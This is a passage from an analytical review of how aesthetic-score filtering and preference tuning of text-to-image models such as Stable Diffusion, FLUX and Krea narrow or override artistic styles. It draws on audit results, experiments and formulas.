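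|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Most scores lie close together, so raising the cut-off from 5 to 6.5 makes the set almost 1,000 times smaller.

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the scores of 39 million LAION images, already filtered for size and shape, form a bell curve centred on about 5. Low-scoring images tend to have a lot of text and little colour, while high-scoring ones are professional-looking photographs and paintings with a clear main subject and no scribbles. The paper treats this as a sign that the predictor's scores match human taste. But selecting images by these scores could also narrow the range of styles, because engravings often have little colour and rough sketches can look like scribbles.

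### Which paintings reach 6.5

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) ran the predictor on two art collections. It mostly counted pictures that scored 6.5 or more, because researchers often treat that score as a mark of high quality and fine-tune image generators on the 6.5 subset.

The first collection was WikiArt, with 81,444 images, mostly by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the images but 73% of those that scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of 107 Warhols reached 6.5, but 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city streets, did.

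Those two painters account for about 16% of the WikiArt images that reached 6.5. If all their works count as cityscapes, leaving them out means only about 4% of the remaining cityscapes reached 6.5, compared with 5% of portraits and 4% of landscapes. Cityscapes may therefore score higher overall mostly because the predictor gives high scores to pictures like theirs.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score measures photorealism more than general aesthetic quality, but their results only partly support this. Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones (5.89 against 5.87). In their second collection, from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, European paintings had a higher median than photographs (5.73 against 5.40). Of the 177 museum images that reached 6.5, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, and Hokusai had the most of any artist, with 32. Woodblock prints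 have strong outlines and areas of flat colour, so they don't look much like photographs. The predictor seems to give higher scores to recognisable scenes with appealing colours, in a range of styles that excludes abstraction.

Style and subject are hard to separate in these results because Impressionists painted many landscapes and abstract paintings have no recognisable subject. A better test of how style affects the predictor's scores would compare portraits in different styles.

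### Paintings against photographs of objects

The museum collection has 249,351 images, so the 177 that reached 6.5 are only 0.07% of it. None came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor judges art by white, western tastes, though they acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may be part of the reason. The results by department suggest that it is a large part:

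| Department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more | Scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 | 483 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 | 1,240 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 | 12 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 | 3 |
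| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 | 7 |

Many images in the lower rows are photographs of objects, such as statues, pots and furniture. European objects also scored low, and Greek and Roman art, which Westerners have admired for centuries, had the lowest median score in the museum.

The African, Islamic and Egyptian departments have 32,514 images between them. If these scored 6.5 or higher as often as images of European sculpture and decorative arts, the expected number would be 0.86, with about a 42% chance of none. At a cut-off of 6, the expected number would be 10, and 18 images reached it. The zeros are therefore almost no evidence that the predictor penalises these cultures, beyond any effect of the kind of image the museum has of their art.

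Whatever the reason for the low scores, a filter with this preference could leave a generator with little African or Egyptian art to learn from. But to show that the scores themselves are culturally biased, researchers would need to compare the scores of similar works from different cultures, such as Persian miniatures and European manuscript paintings.

### Where the taste came from

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's 428,632 training images to three sources:

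| Source | Share of images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, from the photography contest site dpchallenge.com | 60% | Members of the site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, AI-generated images | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos, images from the web | 6% | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The contest photographs and their votes date from 2002 to 2012. Most of the AI images have a rating from only one person, and the 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of those ratings. According to the documentation for this set, the raters' taste probably leans towards science, fantasy and the "nerdy". Schuhmann weighted the sources according to which results he liked best.

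These sources probably explain much of the pattern in the predictor's scores. If photographers and fans of AI art supply the ratings, the scores will tend to reflect what they like. The ERNIE Team at Baidu (2026) also report in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* that the predictor scores AI-generated images too highly, and they attribute this to its training data. However, neither group tested the explanation by retraining the predictor without one of the sources. Retraining such a simple model would take little compute, and would show whether the contest photographs are responsible for the low scores of abstract paintings. CLIP could also contribute, because the predictor can only distinguish pictures by differences that CLIP represents.

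Averaging the ratings is another likely cause. If half the voters give an unusual photograph 9 and the other half give it 3, while everyone gives a pleasant sunset 7, the averages are 6 and 7. Only the sunset passes a cut-off of 6.5, even though half the voters prefer the unusual picture. According to Taylor and colleagues, the researchers who collected AVA kept the whole distribution of votes because they thought that a score means little without its context. In their data, pictures with widely split votes tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from the averages, which hide such splits.

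AVA's voters also compared photographs within themed contests. Photographs in contests about unpleasant emotions, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A predictor trained on these scores may mark down dark or disturbing pictures however well made they are, which would disadvantage any style that often depicts such subjects.

### A cut-off of 5 instead of 6.5

Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on images that scored 5 or more. The audit gives no counts at that cutoff, but based on its median scores, more than half of the abstract paintings would fail (median 4.94) and most Cubist paintings would pass (median 5.50).

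The medians and the counts above 6 also allow a rough estimate of how many would pass. For Cubism, the median is halfway between 5 and 6. If the scores spread equally to both sides, the share below 5 should match the share above 6, which is 9%, so about 91% would pass. For other styles, one can assume that the scores follow a bell curve with median m and standard deviation σ. If the observed share above 6 begins z standard deviations above the median, then

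σ = (6 − m) / z

share scoring 5 or more = Φ((m − 5) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle.

| Type of picture | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more | Scoring 5 or more (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% | 99% |
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% | 97% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% | 91% |
| The Metropolitan Museum's drawings and prints | 5.06 | 0.02% | 56% |
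| Pop art | 5.05 | 0.1% | 54% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0% | 46% |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0% | about 40% |

The last estimate is the least certain, because no abstract painting scored above 6. The method works reasonably well where it can be checked against the audit. It predicts that nine Cubist paintings would score 6.5 or more, and 12 did. It also predicts that about 92% of Picasso's works would score at least 5, although almost none reached 6.5.

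A cut-off of 5 would therefore reduce the ratio of abstract to Impressionist paintings by more than half. This narrows the range of styles considerably, but far less than the complete exclusion at 6.5.

Abstract paintings also score higher than the average web image. About 40% of those in WikiArt score 5 or more, compared with only a quarter of LAION's English-captioned images, so the filter could have made abstract paintings more common in the training set. But Stable Diffusion's developers excluded small images for much of the training, and about half of the larger images score 5 or more. Among larger images, the filter would make abstract paintings slightly less common and Impressionist ones about twice as common. Both calculations assume that paintings in LAION score like the clean reproductions in WikiArt, but many of LAION's copies probably come from shops and blogs, and show the picture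 in a frame or with text over it.

Ren and colleagues estimate that 32.9% of the images with scores of 5 or more contain artwork. They don't explain how they made the estimate, but even if the true figure is half as large, the filter did not keep art out. In unfiltered LAION, drawings, paintings and graphics make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images, judging by the hand labels of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, since a photograph of a statue contains artwork but isn't a drawing or painting, but they are compatible with a filter that raised the share of art.

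Losing even 60% of a well-known artist's images would make little difference. Stable Diffusion's training data had about 11,000 images by Mondrian. If 40% passed the filter, 4,400 would remain, more than ten times the number that Verma and colleagues estimate a model needs. An abstract painter with 400 images would be left with 160, too few by their estimates. The filter is therefore most likely to keep a model from learning a style that was already rare.

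### The filter came after the first third of training

Stable Diffusion could have learned a style early in training even if too few images in that style scored above the later aesthetic cut-off. CompVis, which developed the model, reports in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that version 1.1 trained for 431,000 steps with no aesthetic cut-off. Version 1.2 continued from there for 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, were at least 512 pixels in each direction and probably had no watermark. Version 1.4 continued from version 1.2 for 225,000 steps on a set with the same aesthetic cut-off.

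About 37% of the training steps for Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no aesthetic filter. At 2,048 images per step, these steps used roughly 880 million training examples, including repeats. Abstract paintings, rough sketches and museum pots could appear among them. The network could have learned these styles and then forgotten some of them during the filtered steps, or kept the ability to draw them but used it less.

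The imitation thresholds are weak evidence that the model did not forget much. For artists, they are almost the same in version 1.1, which had no aesthetic filter, and version 1.5, which did. If the filtered steps had badly damaged the model's knowledge of artists, version 1.5 would probably need more images to imitate an artist. But the thresholds summarise hundreds of artists, so they could hide a loss among the abstract painters.

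### Training with and without a filter

Taylor and colleagues scored existing images and trained no generator, so their audit can't show how the filter affects what a model draws. Several other groups have trained generators on filtered and unfiltered data, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of LAION's predictor on style.

In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared training on LensArt, a filtered collection of 250 million images, with training on its unfiltered source. The filtered data raised the average aesthetic score of the generated pictures from 5.07 to 5.20, and the pictures matched their prompts about equally well. Developers want this benefit from such a filter, but it is small. The higher score could also mean that the model moved towards a narrower range of styles, but the researchers did not test this.

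Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *LACON*, trained the same model on 110 million images and on five filtered versions of that collection:

| Share of images kept | GenEval (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.3 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 62.1 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 64.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | 68.0 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 67.0 | 13.5 |

Light filtering helped slightly and heavy filtering hurt. But the filters also removed images for watermarks, blur, brightness and lack of detail, so the effect of the aesthetic scores alone is unknown. (Those scores came from a newer predictor whose scale differs from LAION's.) The smallest set had only about 5.5 million images, and training went through it more than 50 times, compared with fewer than three times for the full collection. The poor results may come from this repetition rather than from a narrower range of styles.

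Liang and colleagues also tried keeping every image and giving the network its quality scores as extra input. At generation time, the program sets the score high. This gave better results than any of the filters, with a GenEval score of 70.9 and an FID of 12.0. The method has a clear advantage for rare styles because the model still trains on low-scoring pictures. A high score setting might push its drawings away from those styles, but a user could lower it. A missing style would then become a style override, which is much easier to fix. Only one of the five sample comparisons of rare subjects has a prompt that names a medium, a pastel portrait of an elderly woman, which is too little to show whether the method works for styles in general.

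In *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on simple properties such as brightness, colour saturation and watermarks. It kept 43% of about 1.18 billion images. They dropped the filter because the model trained on the filtered images did slightly worse on GenEval (0.624 against 0.648) and much worse on OneIG, an average of five scores that include style and diversity (0.348 against 0.436). Almost all of the OneIG loss came from the score for writing text in pictures, which fell from 0.524 to 0.118. The other four scores fell by less than 0.01 on average, so the result is not evidence of a large loss of style.

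Simple rules like these may be harder on line drawings than the aesthetic predictor is. One of them sets a minimum for entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels in a picture are:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where each p is the share of pixels with a particular grey level. A woodcut in pure black and white has only two levels, so its entropy is at most 1. The loosest filter in the LACON experiment requires 2, and the one that Xu and colleagues tested requires 4, presumably on the same scale. Scans of real woodcuts contain some greys from the paper and the edges of the lines, so some of them would pass. Both filters also exclude very bright pictures, which is a problem for a sketch that leaves nearly all of the white paper bare.

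Filters also affect fine-tuning. *Alchemist* (2025) reports that models tuned on images chosen by standard aesthetic and quality scorers matched their prompts less well and had more visual faults than models tuned on the paper's own selection. One of the standard selections first removed monochrome and very simple images.

Aesthetic filters remain common, although Krea 2's developers limit their use. *HiDream-I1* (2025) used LAION's scoring model to discard images below a cut-off. Its successor, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), also filters by aesthetic score, but its developers try to keep realistic, artistic and design-oriented pictures. The ERNIE Team sort images into 10,000 categories and then favour the higher-scoring images within each one. If woodcuts have their own category, they are compared mainly with other woodcuts. This protects low-scoring styles only partly, because categories with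 low average scores also get less weight.

Reward models, which developers use in preference tuning, can give high scores to similar styles, so a finished generator's narrow range of styles might not come from the filter. Comparing Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 and 1.2 is a fairly clean way to study the filter itself. Anyone could give both versions the same prompts for abstract paintings, pencil sketches and Impressionist landscapes. If version 1.2 drew the abstract paintings and pencil sketches worse, despite 515,000 more steps of training, the change in training images would be the likely cause. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because the extra training could have outweighed the harm from the filter.

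## Tuning on human preferences and the loss of unpopular styles

Preference tuning adjusts a model after pretraining, whereas an aesthetic filter removes images before the model can learn from them. Tuning can still make a style almost disappear from the model's output, because it makes the pictures that people tend to like more probable and others less probable. It has also made some recent generators less responsive to explicit requests for blurred, gloomy or garish pictures. The damage varies a great deal with the scores that developers tune on, and researchers detected none from some kinds of tuning.

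### How tuning changes the odds

Developers usually start by showing people two pictures for the same prompt and asking which they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to give each picture a score, r. In the usual recipe, the scores have to predict the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A picture that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons between the two.

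The generator then draws pictures, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. If nothing held this process back, the generator would end up drawing only the few pictures with the highest scores. Developers can therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, use a goal of this kind, which amounts to maximising

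average reward − β × KL(tuned model, pretrained model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's pictures depart from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (They write α for β.) For a given prompt, the ideal solution is

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each picture keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

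Suppose that 1% of a model's dog pictures are woodcuts and that woodcuts score 2 points lower than the rest. With β = 1, their share becomes

0.01 × e⁻² / (0.01 × e⁻² + 0.99) ≈ 0.14%

or about one picture in 730. No woodcut has left the training data, and people would still have chosen the woodcut in 12% of comparisons. Halving β to 0.5 brings the share down to about one in 5,400.

Woodcuts survive tuning much better when the prompt asks for one. If 99% of the pictures for "a woodcut of a dog" were woodcuts before tuning, the same 2-point gap at β = 1 leaves 93%. But at β = 0.25 only 3% remain, so the model no longer just has a narrow default but overrides the requested style almost every time. This assumes that the reward model scores the woodcut lower even when the prompt asks for one. If it gave enough credit for following the prompt, the woodcut would score higher and tuning would make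 woodcuts more common.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop short of it or use no penalty. Kang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the score from LAION's aesthetic predictor. Two existing methods that optimized the score directly, without a penalty, reached high scores, but their pictures became much less varied and matched their prompts less well. Kang and colleagues' own method, which includes the penalty, kept more variety. They measured differences between pictures in general, so their results don't show which styles were lost.

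### Asking for bad pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested what happens when a user wants an image that most people would score low. They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and 12 visual qualities (such as clarity, brightness, colour and emotion) from an existing guide for rating images. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities at random and had Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, write a prompt for the "bad" end of each, with effects such as blur, harsh colours or gloom.

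Each generator drew one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the unusual prompt. Qwen3-VL then judged which picture better fitted the unusual prompt. A generator succeeded if the picture drawn from the unusual prompt fitted it better, even by a small margin.

| Model | What the tuning aimed at | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Starting point | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | High scores from HPSv2.1, a reward model, and CLIP | 36.3% |
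| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 59.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Starting point | 71.7% |
| Playground 2.5 | General attractiveness | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point | 70.7% |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Right objects with the right properties | 72.3% |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | High scores from PickScore, a reward model | 68.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | One team's taste | 78.3% |
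| Nano Banana, from Google | Not published | 99.0% |

About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's picture from the unusual prompt fitted that prompt no better than the ordinary picture did. This happened 44% of the time with FLUX.1-dev, so the extra tuning accounts for about 20 percentage points. Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev had also been through some aesthetic tuning before its release. If so, the comparison understates the total effect of tuning.

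The two models tuned to follow prompts did slightly better than their starting points, so further tuning isn't harmful in itself.

The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore is a partial exception even among the models tuned for attractiveness. It succeeded on six fewer prompts out of 300, well within chance (p = 0.57), though the data are also compatible with a drop several points larger. Its unusual pictures still became more conventional, with their average score against the ordinary caption rising from 6.5 to 10.7 on HPSv3, another reward model. The gap between its ordinary and unusual pictures shrank by almost half. The model apparently still responded to most of the prompts, but more weakly, and the success rate doesn't reflect this because any advantage, however small, counts as a success.

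Nano Banana shows that a model can make attractive pictures by default and still draw an ugly one on request. Its ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, about the same as FLUX.1-dev's 12.2, while its unusual ones averaged 2.7. Google has not published how it trained the model, so the result does not show how to achieve this.

### How far to trust the judge

Qwen3-VL both wrote the unusual prompts and judged the results. It might recognise its own wording more readily than a person would, or count an effect that a person would miss. Guo and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 18 people, who rated 40 examples between them. If ties count as failures, as they do in the success rates, the model agreed with people 85% of the time. The researchers left out images that might upset the raters, so the comparison provides little evidence about the gloomier prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed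 with Qwen3-VL's choices at about the same rate.

A judge that is wrong 15% of the time could easily shift a success rate by several points. Its errors are less likely to have created the 20-point gap between DanceFlux and FLUX.1-dev, since the same judge evaluated both sets of pictures and its instructions didn't include which model had drawn them.

A second test makes it less likely that DanceFlux simply could not interpret the prompts. Guo and colleagues gave it pictures in which Nano Banana had already produced the requested effects, repeated the prompt, and had it redraw them at medium strength. DanceFlux still cleaned up the pictures, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.1 points on average. FLUX.1 Krea raised them by 2.2, so even the better model made the pictures look more conventional.

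The FLUX models could still draw the unwanted effects. Negative guidance, which steers each drawing step away from a description such as "sharp and bright", often brought the effects back, sometimes more strongly than in Nano Banana's pictures. It needs careful adjustment for each case. Because it adds no training images, most of what looked like a missing ability was style override.

### Scores that favour the wrong picture

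Tuning can only go wrong in this way if the reward model gives a higher score to the picture that ignores the prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this directly by showing reward models both pictures from a pair, together with the unusual prompt. They counted how often the higher score went to the picture that Qwen3-VL had judged the better fit, leaving out ties:

| Scoring model | Trained on people's preferences? | Picked the better fit |
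|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

The prompts were evidently not too complicated for small models, since BLIP and CLIP could handle them and only estimate whether a picture and a text match. HPSv2.1, PickScore, MPS and ImageReward each started from a BLIP-type or CLIP-type model and did worse after learning people's preferences, and HPSv3 did worse than chance.

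The high figures overstate how well the scorers did, because the other statistics that Guo and colleagues report imply that the picture from the unusual prompt was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs or more. A scorer that always picked that picture would have come close to BLIP without reading the prompt. On a measure that allows for this imbalance, where 0.5 is chance, BLIP scored 0.89, which is good but not nearly perfect, and HPSv3 still failed, with 0.39.

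The scores are also consistent with what happened to the generators. PickScore usually gave the better-fitting image a higher score, and the generator tuned on it lost almost none of its success rate. HPSv2.1 picked the better-fitting image at close to chance, and DanceFlux, which ByteDance had tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, lost a great deal of its success rate. Two cases with different starting models are too few to establish a rule, but the formula would predict this result. The test takes little compute, so a developer could run it on a reward model before using that model to tune a generator.

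### Sad faces and old paintings

Emotion is closer to content than to style, but a style such as Expressionism often conveys anguish, so a model that cannot draw anguish will draw that style badly. Guo and colleagues generated happy pictures and used Nano Banana to change only the emotion to a negative one. They gave reward models both versions of each picture, with a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited picture higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

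The generators followed a similar pattern. On prompts that were neutral except for one mention of an emotion, BLIP rated DanceFlux's pictures 0.27 for anger and 0.36 for sadness, against 0.51 and 0.48 for FLUX.1-dev. DanceFlux scored higher for happiness (0.61 against 0.50). It also tended to sanitize pictures meant as social criticism, including one about the horror of war. Guo and colleagues call this a form of censorship, though they accept that the developers probably didn't intend it. They didn't quantify it because they think a picture's critical force can't be measured, so these examples are weaker evidence than the faces.

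The reward models also scored about 10,000 real artworks in many styles, using factual captions written by Qwen3-VL. The artworks scored much lower than AI-generated pictures, and on some reward models they scored lower than even the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73 with a prompt that asked for Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 3.

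Reward models learn mostly from AI-generated pictures, so their scores for photographs of old canvases may be unreliable. Guo and colleagues reply that tuning on a low score will discourage the style whatever the reason for the score. This is only partly right, because tuning discourages Fauvism only if a glossier picture scores higher *for the same prompt*. If a reward model gave every possible picture for a prompt 10 points less, Z would shrink by the same factor as each picture's weight, and the tuned model would be unchanged. The paintings and the generated pictures had different captions, so their scores don't show whether tuning would discourage Fauvism. The paired tests with blur, gloom and emotions are much better evidence because they compare pictures for the same prompt.

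### Counting the styles that remain

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied conventional art styles, rather than qualities such as blur and gloom, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with four methods and then used 800 prompts that combined everyday subjects with 27 styles from WikiArt, such as Rococo, Pointillism and Fauvism.

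To measure style coverage, they used CSD to find the WikiArt painting closest in style to each generated picture. They counted the different paintings matched and estimated how many there would be with unlimited generated pictures. Then they divided that estimate by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generated pictures ranged as widely in style as the real ones. CSD responds partly to content, and few WikiArt paintings show subjects such as fire hydrants, so even a very good model would probably score below 1.

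| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Tuning steps | HPSv2.1 score | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further tuning | 0 | 0.310 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.044 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.234 |
| D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method | 20 | 0.343 | 0.253 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward and lost three-quarters of the model's style coverage. DanceGRPO, the method behind DanceFlux, lost about a quarter. Every prompt named the style, so the loss is style override and not just a narrower default. Adding CLIP's score to the reward, which should encourage the model to follow the prompt, raised Flow-GRPO's coverage to 0.133 but lowered DanceGRPO's to 0.108.

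The other two methods widened the range. SRPO did so while lowering the HPSv2.1 score, so in its case the model was not pushed far towards what that reward model favours. D²-Align raised both. It tries to correct the reward model before using it. Chen and colleagues had noticed that HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture for a prompt about minimalism, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. They automated this by searching for a vector b that does the job of such a word. If e is the prompt's vector, the corrected version is

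e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, rescaled to unit length. This is the same kind of exaggeration as guidance. The search keeps the generator fixed and looks for the b that gives its existing pictures the highest corrected scores, which presumably leaves less to gain from turning glossy.

The two methods that widened the range of styles ran for 20 steps, while the two that narrowed it ran for 300. Part of D²-Align's advantage may therefore come from stopping early, although a step is not equivalent across methods and Chen and colleagues used the recommended or published settings. A fairer comparison would plot style coverage against reward for all four methods at every stage of tuning.

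People's judgments agree with the measure. Twenty raters saw sets of pictures for 20 style templates and chose the model whose pictures best showed the requested variety. They chose D²-Align 37.3% of the time, untuned FLUX.1-dev 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

D²-Align trains on the generator's own pictures, so it adds no new artworks. FLUX.1-dev had therefore probably learned the additional styles already, and its weak response to style names came partly from suppression that a little tuning could undo.

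### The case for a pleasing default

Most people who type "a dog in a park" want a nice picture, and few want to specify the lighting. Tuning a model on average preferences gives these users what they want with less effort on their part. The model needs some default style, and there is an obvious argument for using the one that most people choose in a direct comparison.

Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists as a statistical fact, but they object that tuning treats it as each user's preference when it belongs to "an imaginary, abstract person". They compare the result to a pineapple-sorting machine that throws out sour fruit even when a customer has ordered it. They also doubt that developers always have the user in mind, since bland pictures also protect a company's reputation. They argue that if almost every generated picture is cheerful and flawless, people will see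 a sanitised version of the world.

The pineapple argument is convincing for explicit requests. If someone asks for a blurred, gloomy street, other users' taste is irrelevant. The argument is much weaker against an attractive default for people who don't specify a style. Nano Banana's results suggest that developers can offer both an attractive default and the styles people ask for, so the popularity of a glossy look is a poor excuse for failing to draw anything else.

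The worry about a sanitised world does apply to defaults, and it is more serious the more people keep them. Guo and colleagues give no evidence on how many people do.

### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

On July 31, 2025, the image-generation company Krea (2025) released FLUX.1 Krea, developed with Black Forest Labs, the makers of FLUX. Krea tuned it to its own team's taste, without trying to represent the average user. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement, calls the model "opinionated".

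Its main target was the "AI look". Krea had already complained about soft textures, excessive contrast and boring compositions when it announced an earlier model, as quoted in *Hands-on with Krea 1*. Krea's explanation, quoted at length in *the rise of opinionated models*, gives three causes. Developers concentrated on benchmarks for qualities such as legible text and the right number of fingers, and neglected how the images looked. They also relied on the same few aesthetic scorers. Krea found LAION's predictor heavily biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, and considers such models useful for discarding bad pictures but not for choosing good ones. Finally, developers merged many people's tastes into one score.

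Krea's example of this last problem is a user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scores their own favourite 9, the other's favourite 3 and a glossy illustration 7. As with the split votes on unusual photographs, the compromise has the highest average, 7 against 6 for each favourite. If a model starts out drawing the three styles equally often, tuning on the averages at β = 1 makes 58% of its pictures glossy illustrations, which neither user likes best. Tuning on the first user's scores alone makes 88% of them fashion photographs. That suits the first user, but the second gets a minimalist drawing only about once in 460 pictures unless the prompt asks for one.

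According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's write-up, Krea deliberately narrows its model's range of styles: pretraining should cover as many looks as possible, and later training should concentrate the model on the desired ones. According to *FLUX 1 Krea*, a third-party guide, the team started from a raw version of FLUX, trained it on pictures they had picked by hand and on output from their earlier model, and then tuned it on preferences.

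FLUX.1 Krea succeeded on 78.3% of Guo and colleagues' unusual prompts, compared with 56% for FLUX.1-dev. But Krea was tuned from a raw model that had not been through aesthetic tuning, rather than from FLUX.1-dev. Guo and colleagues note that its advantage may come from that raw model or from lighter tuning afterwards, and they can't separate these effects from the choice to follow one team's taste. A direct test would tune the same raw model twice for the same number of steps, once on Krea's preferences and once on those of a large, mixed group.

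There is also little evidence that the model handles a wider range of art styles. Black Forest Labs describes its focus as aesthetic photography, and waxy skin and blurred backgrounds are mainly faults of photographs. The side-by-side trials in *the rise of opinionated models* all reproduce photographs: a cat on a cabinet, a bearded man with a tote bag and a person in a red cape. The essay prefers Krea's cat to the one from OpenAI's model, but notes that OpenAI's followed the description more closely. With only three pictures and one viewer, the trials show little more than that the models' looks differ.

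A studio with a particular taste could reasonably want its own opinionated model, and according to the essay, such models are likely to become more common as tuning gets cheaper. Each one serves people who share its makers' taste, so they suit a general audience less well. For Krea 2, the company put more emphasis on using a broad range of training images. Writing about that model, Lee and colleagues argue that filters for aesthetics and quality are biased and can reject a blurry picture even when the blur shows movement.

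## Krea 2 and MegaStyle, two attempts at a stylistically broad training set

Krea made FLUX.1 Krea by tuning another developer's model, but for Krea 2 it chose the training images from the start. It released Krea 2 on June 22, 2026, as a downloadable model with 12 billion weights. Krea says the model can render styles that other models flatten into a generic look. *MegaStyle*, a 2026 paper from Tongji University, Tencent and other institutions, instead used an existing image generator to draw 1.4 million pictures from descriptions of 170,000 styles.

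Krea kept AI-made images out of pretraining, while the MegaStyle collection contains only AI-made images. Each choice suits the project's purpose. Neither project trained matching text-to-image models on a broad and a narrow collection, so neither shows how much the extra breadth helps.

### What Krea removed from pretraining

Lee and colleagues began with billions of images and tried to remove only five kinds: duplicates and images of over-represented concepts, images that captioning models keep describing badly, images that teach the model unwanted habits, images too intricate to learn at low resolution, and AI-made images. They deliberately kept many unattractive pictures because, if the captions are accurate, the model learns what the unwanted look is and users can steer away from it.

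Pretraining ran at 256, then 512, then 1,024 pixels, with most of the compute spent at the low resolutions. Lee and colleagues introduced aesthetic and quality scores only as the resolution rose, and used them to drop extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring images more often. This filtering was much gentler than Stable Diffusion's aesthetic-score cut-off of 5, which probably removed more than half of the abstract paintings.

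Some of the simpler filters may have done more harm to rare styles. The model tended to draw flat-coloured backgrounds and stray borders, so the team removed images that encouraged this, using measures such as colour entropy and the share of pure white or black pixels. Like the simple rules in the LACON experiment, these could exclude woodcuts, sparse sketches and flat posters. Another filter removed images with extreme textures and noise, which might have included dense hatching. Lee and colleagues warn that aesthetic scores are biased but do not discuss this risk. They publish no thresholds or counts by medium, so the loss could range from negligible to serious.

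The team took more care with duplicates. A common method reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and removes pictures whose fingerprints match. The default version ignored colour and often matched pictures that were not duplicates. For example, it could have treated a series of screen prints in different colours as one picture. The team switched to a finer fingerprint and added a second one for colour.

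To caption each picture, one program read any text in it, and a captioning model then wrote a long description using that text and any other recorded information, such as camera settings or known names. A cheaper language model rewrote the description at several lengths. These captions should preserve more style words than CommonCanvas's one-line captions did, if the captioning model recognises the style.

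### Keeping uncommon material

For midtraining, Lee and colleagues instead started by choosing sources with good stylistic coverage. They then grouped similar images into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, so they could take fewer images from the crowded clusters and keep the uncommon images.

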